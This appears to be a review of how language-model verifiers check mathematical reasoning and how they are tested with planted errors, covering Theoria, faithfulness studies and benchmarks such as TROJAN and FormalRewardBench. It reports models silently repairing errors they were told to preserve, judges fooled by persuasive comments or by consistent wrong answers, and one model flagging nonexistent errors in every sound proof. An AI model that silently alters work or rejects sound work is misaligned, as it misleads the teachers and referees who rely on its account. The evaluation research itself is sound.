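Theoria's solver can search the web and writes its answer in ordinary prose. The rewriter then turns the answer into a witness, and is instructed to add each premise in a separate step before using it. If the rewriter finds a false fact or an unjustified inference in the solver's reasoning, it can reject the answer before it reaches any judge.

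Specialised judges check the steps in parallel. The computation judge redoes each calculation from scratch and looks for hidden assumptions. The citation judge checks that the cited result exists and applies, and another judge looks in the problem for the facts that the answer calls "given". Their prompts include a warning that language models invent things and an instruction to find errors rather than decide whether a step seems plausible.

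Judges with such prompts also object to harmless omissions, so another model, the pedantry filter, reviews each rejection. The judge must number its objections, and the filter can overrule the rejection only if all of them are pedantic, so a single real error still blocks the step.

Some objections are fair but have a standard reply. Theoria can add a convention as an explicit premise if specialists would assume it by default, a published source states it, and adding it fully resolves the objection. The final record lists each added convention. Adding conventions might have prevented the false alarms of Sun's strict agent, which all came from unstated conventions. It would not justify the division by x, because no convention says that an unknown is nonzero.

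If an objection survives, it goes back to the rewriter, which can correct the witness or have the solver produce a new answer. After a limited number of attempts, Theoria either certifies the answer or declines to, without giving a confidence score.

In the example, the rewriter could repair the witness by adding the missing reason why x is not zero before the division. The division would then be valid and the invented theorem unnecessary. Theoria could then certify the answer 5, but the certificate would cover a better argument than the one the solver wrote.

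Some of these stages can also let errors through. Saldivar and Slivinski warn that the filter may dismiss a real objection and that Theoria may accept a doubtful assumption as a convention.

### Must a hidden premise surface?

A verifier of this kind can miss an error because the witness does not show it, or because the witness shows it and the judge overlooks it. Saldivar and Slivinski write the total as

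P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge miss | exposed),

where the last factor is the chance that the judge overlooks an error that the witness does show. Suppose witnesses leave out 10% of hidden premises and judges overlook 10% of the others. The verifier then misses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 19%. A perfect judge would reduce this only to 10%. The claim for Theoria is that rewriting reduces the share of errors that are never exposed, mainly for hidden premises and fabricated citations, while the rest depends on how good the judge is.

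Suppose a step depends on a hidden premise, such as x ≠ 0, that neither the previous state nor the evidence supplies. A correct judge rejects the step whether or not the new state includes the premise, because adding it is a change without a licence and omitting it leaves the witness incomplete.

The case for rewriting is convincing when the rewrite includes the condition a step depends on, because the judge then has a specific line to check. It is much less convincing when the condition is left out. Suppose the rewriter goes from x² = 5x to x = 5 and gives "divide both sides by x" as the evidence. The rewrite leaves out the condition that x must not be zero, so the judge has to remember it, just as a reader of the original prose would. A judge who is always correct would remember, but would also have rejected the original prose. Rewriting may still help a fallible judge, who now sees the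 division on its own and has instructions to look for hidden assumptions.

Theoria also has no program that computes the changes between two states. The judge has to compare the states itself, which Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge as a limitation. If the rewriter rephrases a whole state when only one entry needs to change, the real change is harder to find.

The argument also leaves out the possibility that the rewriter repairs the fault. The rewriter might supply a good reason for the missing x ≠ 0, as in the repaired witness above, but on the first attempt and without recording that the solver gave no such reason. Every change would then have a licence, and the judges would have nothing to reject. The argument cannot exclude this because it starts from a finished witness, and Saldivar and Slivinski describe no step that compares the witness with the solver's text.

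Rewriting an answer can fix an error without reporting it. This does little harm if the reader only wants a correct answer and the repaired argument is sound, but it matters to a referee or teacher, who needs to know whether the original argument works.

### Do rewriters preserve mistakes?

Careful rewriting can expose hidden premises. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, translated 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements* into Lean, sentence by sentence. Whenever a sentence relied on an assumption, a script tried to prove that assumption and marked a gap if it failed. They found 33 such gaps, 17 gaps of other kinds and two wrong citations. One of those citations, in the English edition, uses a proposition about halving an angle to justify halving a line.

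Human experts checked that these translations matched Euclid's sentences, whereas Theoria relies on a language model to rewrite faithfully. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested how faithfully seven models translate written proofs into Lean. Before each translation, they changed one number or symbol in the proof, or deleted the reason for one step while keeping its conclusion. For example, if a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14 and they changed the 14 to 16, a faithful translation would keep the 16.

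The models mostly restored the original. The table shows how often three of them did so on competition and course problems from the miniF2F collection, excluding translations that matched neither version. ProofBridge and ProofFlow were built for translating proofs.

| Model | Changed number restored | Changed symbol restored | Deleted reason filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.9% | 91.7% | 78.6% |
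| ProofBridge | 60.6% | 55.1% | 86.4% |
| ProofFlow | 67.4% | 73.0% | 71.4% |

The last column is the closest to a hidden premise, because the proof asserts something without support and the rewriter must not add any. Gemini added support in about four out of five cases.

These rates may overstate the problem for Theoria. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which gives a model an incentive to repair whatever would not compile, while a witness in prose does not have to compile. But Theoria's rewriter receives the judges' objections and tries again, so it has a similar incentive from the second attempt on.

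Real mistakes show the same tendency, though less strongly. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean and explains the result in plain language. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the system corrected it despite instructions to preserve errors. So a rewriter can be very accurate on average and still be much less reliable on incorrect steps, which are the ones a verifier most needs to see.

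The students could often tell when the system had misread their steps. When they were shown its readings, they agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful ones. Review by the author is therefore a useful check when the author is a person who knows what they meant.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tried to stop a similar verifier from quietly repairing the proofs it checks. The verifier rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. They instruct the rewriting model not to "silently fix" the proof, and a separate model call compares each module with the original. After the modules have been judged, a final model, the calibrator, returns to the original steps to decide which objections are genuine and which come from the rewriting.

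On 200 competition proofs, removing the comparison with the original made the results only slightly worse. Without the calibrator's judgement, the results were worse than those of a single judge that read the whole original proof. Some of the calibrator's value comes from grading every step again, but the result still suggests that rewriting introduces enough new faults that a verifier should check its objections against the original text.

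### Misread problems and shifting meanings

Even a faithful rewriter and perfect judges would miss some errors. Saldivar and Slivinski state as a proposition that no verifier working from the witness alone can detect an error that leaves every state and every licence looking correct.

Misreading the problem can cause such an error. If S₀ has "at least" where the problem has "at most", the rest of the witness may correctly solve the wrong problem. The judge who compares S₀ with the problem should catch this, but could miss a subtler misreading, as can happen when someone translates a problem into Lean.

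*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes an error that its verifier missed. In a word problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and her parents give her more pennies. The problem asks how many pennies she has now. The solver took "pennies" to mean an amount of money and converted the quarters into 250 pennies. Given that reading, the arithmetic and each later step were correct.

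A word can also change its meaning gradually. Suppose "solution" first means any real number that satisfies x² = 5x, and several steps later in the witness it means only a positive one. Each step might look fine next to the one before it, but x = 0 would have been dropped. A judge who reads the whole argument is more likely to notice the change. Theoria's judges receive the full witness as context, although their task is to assess one change.

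### Earlier step-by-step checking

Before Theoria, Ling and colleagues had GPT-3.5 number the statements in its solutions and list the earlier statements each step relied on. The same model then checked each step, seeing only those earlier statements. In a test on six kinds of problem, where half the solutions were faulty, it caught 54% of the faulty solutions, compared with 7% when it checked each solution as a whole. The share of valid solutions it accepted fell from 97% to 85%.

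Much of the gain came from leaving out irrelevant text. The model's overall accuracy was 69% when it checked each step using only the relevant earlier statements, and 57% when it was given all of them. GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, so a modern judge may gain less from the shorter context.

In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues had a model read an ordinary solution and identify which earlier steps each step depends on, so the solver did not need to list its premises. Checking the steps against these premises made error identification 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate. GPT-4o found 90–94% of the premises, but a single missing premise can make a sound step look unjustified.

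In both methods, a premise is something that the problem or the solution already contains. If the solver divides by x without stating that x is nonzero, that condition will also be missing from the step's premises, and the judge has to notice the omission. Ling and colleagues also let a step use unstated common knowledge, such as the number of days in November. Theoria is stricter, because the rewriter must write each needed condition into a state before a step can use it. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses a similar format, in which each state lists the available assumptions and the current goal. It arranges the states in a tree so that an argument can split into cases, such as m even and m odd.

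It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from rewriting and how much from reading in small pieces. Sun's strict agent did no better overall than a model that read proofs one sentence at a time. But Barkallah and colleagues found that the verifier caught more errors with rewriting, and raised more false objections, than when it judged each step in its original wording in a separate call, with the whole solution in view.

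Their full method also did better on 16 research-level proofs by AI systems, in which mathematicians had identified 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one run found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for a judge reading the original proofs. About three quarters of the objections were correct in both cases. The gain is encouraging, but it is only about three errors and could easily change with another set of proofs.

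### Results on expert exam questions

Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 200 text-only questions drawn at random from HLE-Verified Gold. This is a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by experts in many subjects, that other researchers had checked for mistakes. Nine runs crashed and content filters blocked another six, which left 185.

The solver alone answered 155 of the 185 questions correctly, or 83.8%. Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. Its precision, the share of certified answers that are correct, was therefore 91.4% (95% confidence interval 84.5% to 95.4%). Of the 80 questions Theoria declined, the solver had answered 58 correctly and 22 incorrectly. Theoria therefore held back most of the solver's wrong answers, but also more than a third of the right ones.

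From these counts, the error rate among declined answers is 27.5%, about three times the rate among certified ones. Saldivar and Slivinski also give the error rate for declined answers as 42.5% and as 26.6%, and their headline claim that declined answers are five times as likely to be wrong depends on the 42.5% figure.

The answer key may be wrong in places. Four language models reviewed the nine certified answers that differed from it. They consistently favoured Theoria's answer on two and the key's on one, and the other six remained ambiguous. Saldivar and Slivinski nevertheless report a "favorable" precision of 105 out of 105, which counts all nine as defensible, including the one where the panel favoured the key. The strict figure is safer to use.

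Two simpler verifiers did just as well. Claude Opus and Codex, an OpenAI system running GPT-5.5, each gave every answer a single confidence score, and the researchers counted the 105 highest-scoring answers as certified. The table also includes several ways of combining the verdicts and a version in which Opus could abstain when unsure.

| Verifier | Certified (of 185) | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
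| Theoria | 105 | 96 | 91.4% |
| Opus, 105 highest scores | 105 | 97 | 92.4% |
| Codex, 105 highest scores | 105 | 98 | 93.3% |
| Opus, free to abstain | 148 | 134 | 90.5% |
| At least two of the top three rows agree | 109 | 102 | 93.6% |
| Theoria and Opus agree | 77 | 74 | 96.1% |
| Theoria and Codex agree | 86 | 82 | 95.3% |
| Theoria, Opus and Codex all agree | 67 | 65 | 97.0% |

Certifying 105 answers at random would have given about 88 correct ones, so all three methods did better than chance. They differ by only one or two answers, far too few to rank them. On this evidence, rewriting does not make a certified answer more likely to be correct.

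When Opus could abstain, it certified 43 more answers than Theoria, a net difference of 38 correct answers and five wrong ones. Saldivar and Slivinski stress that Opus therefore lets 14 wrong answers reach the user, compared with nine for Theoria. Theoria's caution is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than losing seven or eight correct ones, which may be true in medicine but probably isn't for homework.

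Theoria adds a record that readers can inspect if a certified answer turns out to be wrong. They can look for the step that failed and the judge that accepted it, which they couldn't do with only a score such as 0.92. The study did not measure whether the record helps people find errors faster.

### Shared errors and voting

The three methods certified different wrong answers. On the 15 questions where at least one method failed, Theoria shared two errors with Opus and four with Codex. Saldivar and Slivinski take this as a sign that different formats expose different errors.

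A difference in format isn't needed to explain the small overlap in the same table. Opus and Codex both judged answers whole, yet they too shared only four errors. The solver gave 30 wrong answers, and each method certified seven or eight of them. If each had picked at random, any two methods would share about two.

Saldivar and Slivinski go further and write that no problem defeats both methods of a pair, but their table lists two questions, p287 and p367, that all three methods got wrong. The claim accompanies a calculation in which someone with the answer key picks the best 105 answers from those that either of two methods certified, and gets all 105 right. This requires only that the two methods certify at least 105 correct answers between them. Opus alone certified 134 correct answers when it could abstain, so the same calculation would give it a perfect score too.

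Voting gives a modest gain. Certifying an answer when at least two methods agree gives 102 correct answers and seven wrong ones, compared with 98 correct and seven wrong for Codex alone. Requiring Theoria and one of the others to agree raises precision to 95% or 96%, but certifies fewer than half of the questions.

A second holistic judge would probably have worked as well as Theoria. The table has no row for agreement between Opus and Codex, but we can calculate it from the other rows. If they agreed on n answers, at least two methods agreed on 77 + 86 + n − 2 × 67, because adding the three pairs counts each of the 67 unanimous answers three times. Setting this equal to 109 gives n = 80. The same calculation for correct answers gives 76, so about 95% of the answers they agreed on were correct.

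### Graduate science questions

Theoria kept its precision on a second test, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. It certified 34 of 65 answers, and 33 of those were correct (97.1%). Most of that precision came from the solver, which was right on 59 of the 65 by itself. A random selection of 34 of the solver's answers would have about an 8% chance of including at most one wrong answer.

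Theoria declined 31 answers, 26 of which were correct. It declined far more often in some subjects than in others, certifying all seven general physics questions but only seven of 22 in organic chemistry. Saldivar and Slivinski say that reasoning about multi-step synthesis in organic chemistry is hard to write as a witness. They suggest that experimental science would need more labels, such as ones for measurements, statistical inferences and modelling assumptions.

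## How are verifiers tested with planted errors?

Theoria's exam results rely on an answer key, which shows whether a certified answer is right but not whether the verifier noticed a particular flaw in the argument. Testing this requires arguments with known flaws. Experts can look for flaws in what models write, as they did for VerifierBench, but this is slow and they may miss some. Planting an error in a sound output is quicker, as Saldivar and Slivinski also did with a set of corrupted proofs. The tester then knows what the error is and where, and can make as many examples of each kind as needed.

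### Making one test item

The following argument is sound.

> Let x be the largest solution of x² = 5x. The number 5 satisfies the equation, so x is at least 5 and therefore not zero. Dividing both sides by x gives x = 5.

A tester can turn it into a test for hidden premises in seven steps.

1. Start from a sound output, such as this one.
2. Choose a class of error, here a hidden premise.
3. Change one thing. Deleting the second sentence removes the reason why x is not zero.
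4. Confirm that the change does damage. Nothing else in the argument rules out zero, so the division is now unjustified, although the answer is still 5.
5. Add the untouched original as a control.
6. Hide the labels, so that the verifier can tell altered outputs from controls only by reading them.
7. Score both the verdict and the location. The verifier should reject the altered version because of the division, and accept the original.

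Finding a sound output is harder than it looks. Even the argument above assumes that a largest solution exists, which the problem implies but a strict verifier might flag. Official competition solutions and machine-checked proofs are safer starting points than a model's solution that only has the right final number.

A tester who chooses the error class in advance can predict which checks should catch it. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) first proves which of its checks should catch which errors, such as minimising a quantity that the problem says to maximise. It then plants those errors to test the predictions.

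Changing one thing at a time keeps the result interpretable. If the tester also changed the final answer to 6, a rejection would not show that the verifier had noticed the missing condition.

### Mutation testing and the harmless change

Programmers have used the same idea since the 1970s to evaluate their tests. In mutation testing, a tool makes a small change to a working program, such as turning "age ≥ 18" into "age > 18", and runs the program's tests again. If a test fails, the tests have caught the change. If they all pass, none of them checks the result for a person aged exactly 18. The share of altered programs, or mutants, that the tests catch shows how thorough the tests are.

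*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir et al., 2026) applies mutation testing to verifiers of reasoning. The paper's verifier, VERA, checks a language model's explanation of why a piece of code does or does not have a security flaw. The model must give this explanation as a structured record of the variables, the operations on them, the paths through the code and the conclusion. A program can plant an error by editing one field, for example by deleting a step or reversing the verdict. Hu and colleagues defined 13 such edits for eight classes of error and made 2,768 altered records.

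Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program. For example, if a counter i starts at 0 and goes up by one each time, a loop that runs "while i < 10" and one that runs "while i ≠ 10" both stop at 10. No test can catch an equivalent mutant, and no general method can recognise all of them.

Changes to an argument can also be harmless. If a tester changes "x is at least 5" to "x is at least 4" in the argument above, the sentence is still true and still shows that x is not zero. A verifier that accepts the altered argument is right, but a tester who did not check the change would record a missed error.

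Suppose a share h of the planted changes is harmless. If d is the verifier's detection rate on real errors and f its false alarm rate, the test will show a detection rate of

(1 − h)d + hf.

A verifier that catches 90% of real errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs would flag 73% of the planted changes if a fifth of them were harmless.

### Controls, hidden labels and location

A verifier that rejects everything catches every planted error. In one experiment in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 reported nonexistent errors in all 247 sound proofs, so its verdicts on the faulty proofs don't show whether it can tell them from sound ones. Prompts can also cause verifiers to reject sound work. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), prompts tuned to make small models better at finding errors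 led them to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

The choice of controls can make a verifier look better than it is. Hu and colleagues preferred to plant errors in records that VERA had already passed, and they ignored any existing faults. They measured false alarms on the altered records by counting how often a check flagged a record whose planted error belonged to a different check. VERA's rule-based checks raised almost no false alarms, but this is partly because of how the records were selected. Controls would be fairer if they came from a source that none of the competing verifiers had screened.

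Hiding the labels also means removing clues to them from the text. If one model writes all the faulty proofs and another writes all the sound ones, a verifier could learn to tell the two models' writing apart. Deleting a passage can leave an abrupt join, and changing a number can make it inconsistent with a formula, which a reader could notice without following the argument. If every item contains an error, the instructions should not reveal this.

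Scoring where the verifier locates the error shows whether it rejected the output for the right reason. *Stress-Testing* counts a correct rejection that names the wrong place as a separate kind of error. Location is easy to score with planted errors because the tester knows which line changed. The scoring rule still has to allow for an error's consequences, since an error planted in step 4 may cause a contradiction in step 7, and the verifier may object to step 7 instead.

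### Errors made by rule

A program can plant errors quickly and reproducibly by following fixed rules. Kim and colleagues made most of HALLMARK's faulty references by changing fields in real records. Rules work well on text with a fixed structure, but they cannot easily identify which numbers matter in ordinary prose.

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested the judge in a published measure of mathematical ability. The measure counts a solution only if its final answer is correct and a judge approves its reasoning. They used rules to make four altered copies of each of 720 solutions with correct answers. Every wrong number was close to the original, for example with two digits swapped. The table shows how often three judges accepted each version. R1-distill is the small model that the measure's designers used as the judge.

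| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer put in throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The last two rows show why it helps to plant related errors in the same solutions. The consistent version contains more wrong statements than the version with only a wrong final answer, so a judge that checked the mathematics should reject it at least as often. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted it more often, which suggests that they rely heavily on whether the reasoning and the answer agree.

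The second row is harder to interpret because the researchers did not check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps. Some may have been in a side calculation or an abandoned attempt, and a lenient judge could read others as typing errors. By the formula above, the share of rejections should rise by (1 − h)(d − f) when the program plants the errors. For V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, Taşaltı and colleagues put the change at no more than 1.5 percentage points in either direction. These judges could therefore be good at detecting real errors only if nearly all the changes were harmless. Even if 80% were harmless, the judges would have rejected real errors at most 7.5 points more often than untouched solutions.

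The starting solutions are a weaker part of the design because Taşaltı and colleagues chose them for their correct final answers, and the reasoning in some may already have been flawed. A judge that rejected one of those controls could therefore have been right. None of the judges was a flagship model, so stronger models may do better.

### Errors made by models, experts and search

A language model can write errors that a simple rule cannot, such as a conclusion that goes slightly beyond the evidence. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to plant errors in scientific papers. The model listed plausible mistakes for each paper's field, then chose passages and rewrote them. It also had to explain how a careful reader could find each error from the paper alone. In a second check, each change was judged together with the surrounding text and related passages.

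The required explanation helps exclude errors that a verifier could not reasonably be expected to find. For example, if a model changed a measured accuracy from 81.2% to 83.2% everywhere in a paper, no reader could detect the error without the original data, so a verifier should not lose marks for missing it.

Errors written by one model may resemble each other and cover a narrower range than the mistakes solvers make. The model may also be unusually good or bad at recognising its own errors. Experts can choose subtler errors and judge their severity, but they are slow. A team that planted errors in competition proofs by hand needed four months to produce 48 of them.

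A fourth method is to try many altered versions and keep those that a particular verifier accepts. This search helps find a verifier's weak points before someone else does, but it can't estimate the ordinary detection rate because it discards the errors that the verifier caught. The surviving errors are also better evidence about the verifier used in the search than about any other. Kong and colleagues used a much milder form of selection when they favoured proofs on which a smaller model gave inconsistent verdicts.

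| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Cheap, repeatable, exact location | Many changes may be harmless or unnatural |
| Language model | Can alter meaning as well as symbols | Errors may share one model's habits |
| Experts | Can control severity and check the result | Slow and expensive |
| Search | Finds specific weaknesses | Cannot estimate an ordinary detection rate |

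### TROJAN: errors that cost a known number of marks

The 48 hand-altered proofs come from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models can judge how serious an error is as well as detect it. The researchers started from the official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where each solution is graded from 0 to 7 points. The marking scheme assigns points to specific parts of each proof, so the researchers picked a target grade and damaged enough parts to lower the score to it. An error in a fundamental step lost more points because later steps depended on it.

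| Error type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logical gap | 27 | 35% |
| Misapplied theorem | 18 | 23% |
| Conceptual error, such as a wrong construction | 12 | 16% |
| Computational slip | 8 | 10% |
| Incomplete justification | 6 | 8% |
| None | 6 | 8% |

Logical gaps are the most common error partly because the researchers found them easy to control, so the mix is weak evidence of which errors models or students make most. The set also has only six sound proofs (labeled "none"), too few to measure a false alarm rate well.

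TROJAN is the researchers' automated version of this procedure. Claude Opus 4.6 receives a problem, its reference solution, the marking scheme, a target score for each part and one example by a human author. It may paraphrase the reference solution where the target is full marks, and it must plant suitable errors where points should be lost. The same model, with a different prompt, then critiques the proof and checks whether the errors match the target. If they do not, the model revises the proof and the critic checks it again. The loop ends when the critic accepts two rounds in a row, or after five rounds.

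This produced 200 altered proofs from four competitions. Because the critic is the same model as the writer, it could share the writer's misjudgements, so the researchers had experts grade a sample of 50. The expert grade matched the intended grade exactly for 67% of the sample and was within one point for 83%, which leaves about one proof in six off by two points or more. The labels may be accurate enough to compare graders on average, but when a grader disagrees with the label on a single proof, the label could be wrong.

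The main results use the 48 hand-made proofs. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by its square, so a difference of three points counts nine times as much as a difference of one. The two experts graded independently and reached a kappa of 0.76. They then resolved their disagreements, and the researchers compared the models' grades with the agreed grades.

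| Grader | Agreement (kappa) | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.76 | 85% |
| Best model, with reference solution and marking scheme | 0.69 | 69% |
| Best model, with the problem and proof only | 0.53 | 54% |

The best model in the middle row was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its grade averaged over 16 attempts. No model reached 0.70, a threshold the researchers took from guidance on automated scoring in education. A gap of 0.07 is small for a sample of 48 proofs of six problems. The shares within one point differ more, which supports the view that the experts were more reliable.

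The marking scheme helped most of the stronger models, but Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 Mini and Kimi-K2.5 came closer to the experts' grades without it. One altered proof deserved no points because it set up the wrong graph at the start. Kimi-K2.5 gave it an average of 0.69 points when given only the problem and the proof, but 7 points in every attempt when also given the reference solution and marking scheme. The faulty proof still mentioned the right theorems in the right order, so it appeared to satisfy the scheme line by line. GPT-5 Mini gave another version of the proof partial credit for steps that it said relied on a mistaken definition.

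Repeating the grading did little to correct such mistakes. Gemini 3 Pro gave most of the proofs the same grade in all 16 attempts, and its grades were 1.4 points too high on average. Ospanov and colleagues got better results by having the model write a defence of each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then judge the defences. This raised Gemini's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 and reduced the average excess to 0.3 points.

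### FormalRewardBench: long proofs and persuasive comments

Proof assistants can confirm planted errors without experts. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs of Lean proofs, each with one correct and one incorrect proof of the same theorem. It is meant to compare models that score proofs during training, where Lean's pass-or-fail verdict gives no credit for a nearly correct proof. A model succeeded on a pair only if it picked the correct proof with the two shown in either order, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

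Claude Opus 4.5 helped to produce the incorrect proofs in five ways, with 50 pairs for each:

- **Minimal change:** alter one name, symbol or assumption in a correct proof.
- **Persuasive comments:** take a failed proof by another model and add comments that explain its steps as if they worked.
- **Python code:** replace the Lean proof with a program that calculates the answer.
- **Typical mistakes:** write a proof with the kinds of error that proof-writing models often make.
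- **Long proof:** write an elaborate proof with many intermediate steps that still fails.

For all but the Python items, the researchers ran Lean to confirm that the incorrect proof failed, and they discarded simple syntax errors. But Lean's standard is stricter than a mathematician's. In one example, a proof that n + 0 = n fails because it uses the rule 0 + n = n, which a human reader might treat as a slip.

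The table shows the share of pairs that each model judged correctly in both orders. Selene and CompassJudger are models trained to judge other models' answers, and DeepSeek-Prover is trained to write Lean proofs.

| Incorrect proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene-1-70B | CompassJudger-14B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal change | 46% | 26% | 44% | 28% | 16% |
| Persuasive comments | 52% | 40% | 44% | 34% | 24% |
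| Python code | 72% | 38% | 96% | 100% | 48% |
| Typical mistakes | 50% | 46% | 18% | 12% | 20% |
| Long proof | 60% | 36% | 20% | 2% | 10% |

The models trained as judges almost always rejected Python code, which they could do by recognising the language. But when the incorrect proof was long, CompassJudger chose the correct one in only one of the 50 pairs. Skill at writing proofs did not carry over to judging them. DeepSeek-Prover chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when that proof came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it was mostly choosing the first proof.

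The test cannot show whether length and confident comments fool judges, because it doesn't separate them from other differences between the proofs. The long proofs are different proofs from the short ones, and the test doesn't include the same failed proofs without comments. Giving a judge each faulty proof twice, once with comments and once without, would isolate the effect of the comments.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 59.8%, but it helped to make every incorrect proof, while the correct ones came from a DeepSeek model. It may have recognised its own style, or been less able to detect its own errors. Ospanov and colleagues left their error-writing model out of the comparison for this reason. The minimal changes are the least affected because almost all the text in both proofs comes from the same model.

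### What a small count can show

A verifier that catches all 20 planted errors in a test may still miss similar errors in the long run. A verifier with a long-run detection rate of 84% would have about a 3% chance of catching all 20 (0.84²⁰). A confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that are reasonably compatible with the test result. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated at the 95% level would contain the true rate.

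The simplest formula adds and subtracts a margin that depends on the observed rate, but the margin shrinks to zero when the verifier catches everything. The Wilson interval, which Taşaltı and colleagues use, avoids this. If the verifier catches a share p of n errors, the interval runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When the verifier catches all n errors, the lower end simplifies to n / (n + 3.84).

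| Errors caught | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72–100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96–100% |

On FormalRewardBench, Opus got 46% of the minimal changes and 60% of the long proofs right. With 50 pairs of each, the same calculation gives intervals of 33–60% and 46–72%, so a new sample could easily reverse the order of the two scores. CompassJudger's scores of 100% and 2% are too far apart for that to happen.

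These intervals assume that the items are independent. Ten errors planted in one proof are not independent, because a verifier that misunderstands the proof may miss them all. Several solutions to one problem are also dependent, though less so. Ospanov and colleagues' 48 proofs cover only six problems, and Taşaltı and colleagues drew 144 solutions from each competition set of about 30 problems. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than a formula based on the number of solutions would give.

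### Comparing two verifiers on the same errors

McNemar's test compares two verifiers on the same items using only the items on which they disagree, because the others don't show which verifier is better. If the verifiers are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

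The table shows two invented tests with 60 planted errors. In both, verifier A catches 45 and verifier B catches 51.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch the error | 45 | 43 |
| Only A catches it | 0 | 2 |
| Only B catches it | 6 | 8 |
| Neither catches it | 9 | 7 |
| p-value | 0.03 | 0.11 |

In the first test, B wins all six disagreements. If the two verifiers were equally good, one of them would win all six by chance in 2 of 64 cases. In the second test, B wins eight of ten, which is less surprising. Both tests give the same totals, so readers can't tell them apart if a paper reports only the two detection rates.

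The test can also compare one verifier's results on two versions of each item, and Taşaltı and colleagues used it this way to compare the plain wrong answer with the consistent one. For Qwen3.6, the p-value was about 3 in 100 trillion, so its preference for consistent wrong answers is very unlikely to be due to chance. For the single changed number, the p-values were between 0.23 and 1. A high p-value does not show that two rates are equal, because a small test can miss a real difference. The limit of 1.5 percentage points is stronger evidence that the changed numbers hardly affected V4-Flash and Qwen3.6.

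## Do observed detection rates match the predicted error classes?

Saldivar and Slivinski predict that Theoria will catch more planted hidden premises and fabricated citations than one judge reading the whole proof, but no more planted arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems. They expect this advantage because Theoria's judges read a witness, which is the answer rewritten as explicit states and labelled changes, and assess one change at a time.

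Rewriting should help with errors that the text never shows, but not with errors that a judge overlooks. A missing condition such as x ≠ 0 leaves no trace in ordinary prose but should appear in a witness as a change that needs a justification. An invented theorem would also have to justify a change, and it can't. But "7 × 8 = 54" is as visible in a paragraph as in a witness. In either format, a judge needs the same knowledge of a real theorem's conditions to recognise that it does not apply.

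The prediction is more convincing for hidden premises and arithmetic than for invented or misapplied theorems. An invented theorem's name is just as visible in prose as a wrong product, so any advantage in catching it more likely comes from having a judge whose only job is to check citations. Theoria's rules forbid a citation from relying on conditions that nobody has established, which ought to help with misapplied theorems too. Dividing by x without showing that x ≠ 0 could count as a hidden premise, for which the theory predicts an advantage, or as a misapplied cancellation rule, for which it predicts none.

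### Two tests with planted errors

In a small test, Saldivar and Slivinski corrupted 24 proofs by hand and added six sound proofs as controls. The errors were seven hidden premises, six fabricated citations, seven arithmetic errors, three misapplied theorems and one case of circular reasoning. Theoria's full procedure, with Claude Opus as the judge, caught all 24. A holistic judge caught 22, missing two of the hidden premises. Neither rejected any of the controls in its final verdict.

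The larger test used 95 machine-generated proofs with one planted error each, spread over 15 subjects from algebra to economics, and 15 sound proofs as controls. GPT-5.5 with web search did all the judging, either as Theoria's specialised judges, which look at one change at a time, or as a single judge reading the whole proof in one call.

| Planted error | Proofs | Caught by step-level judges | Caught by holistic judge | Advantage predicted? |
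|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 32 | 29 (90.6%) | 20 (62.5%) | Yes |
| Fabricated citation | 20 | 20 (100%) | 18 (90.0%) | Yes |
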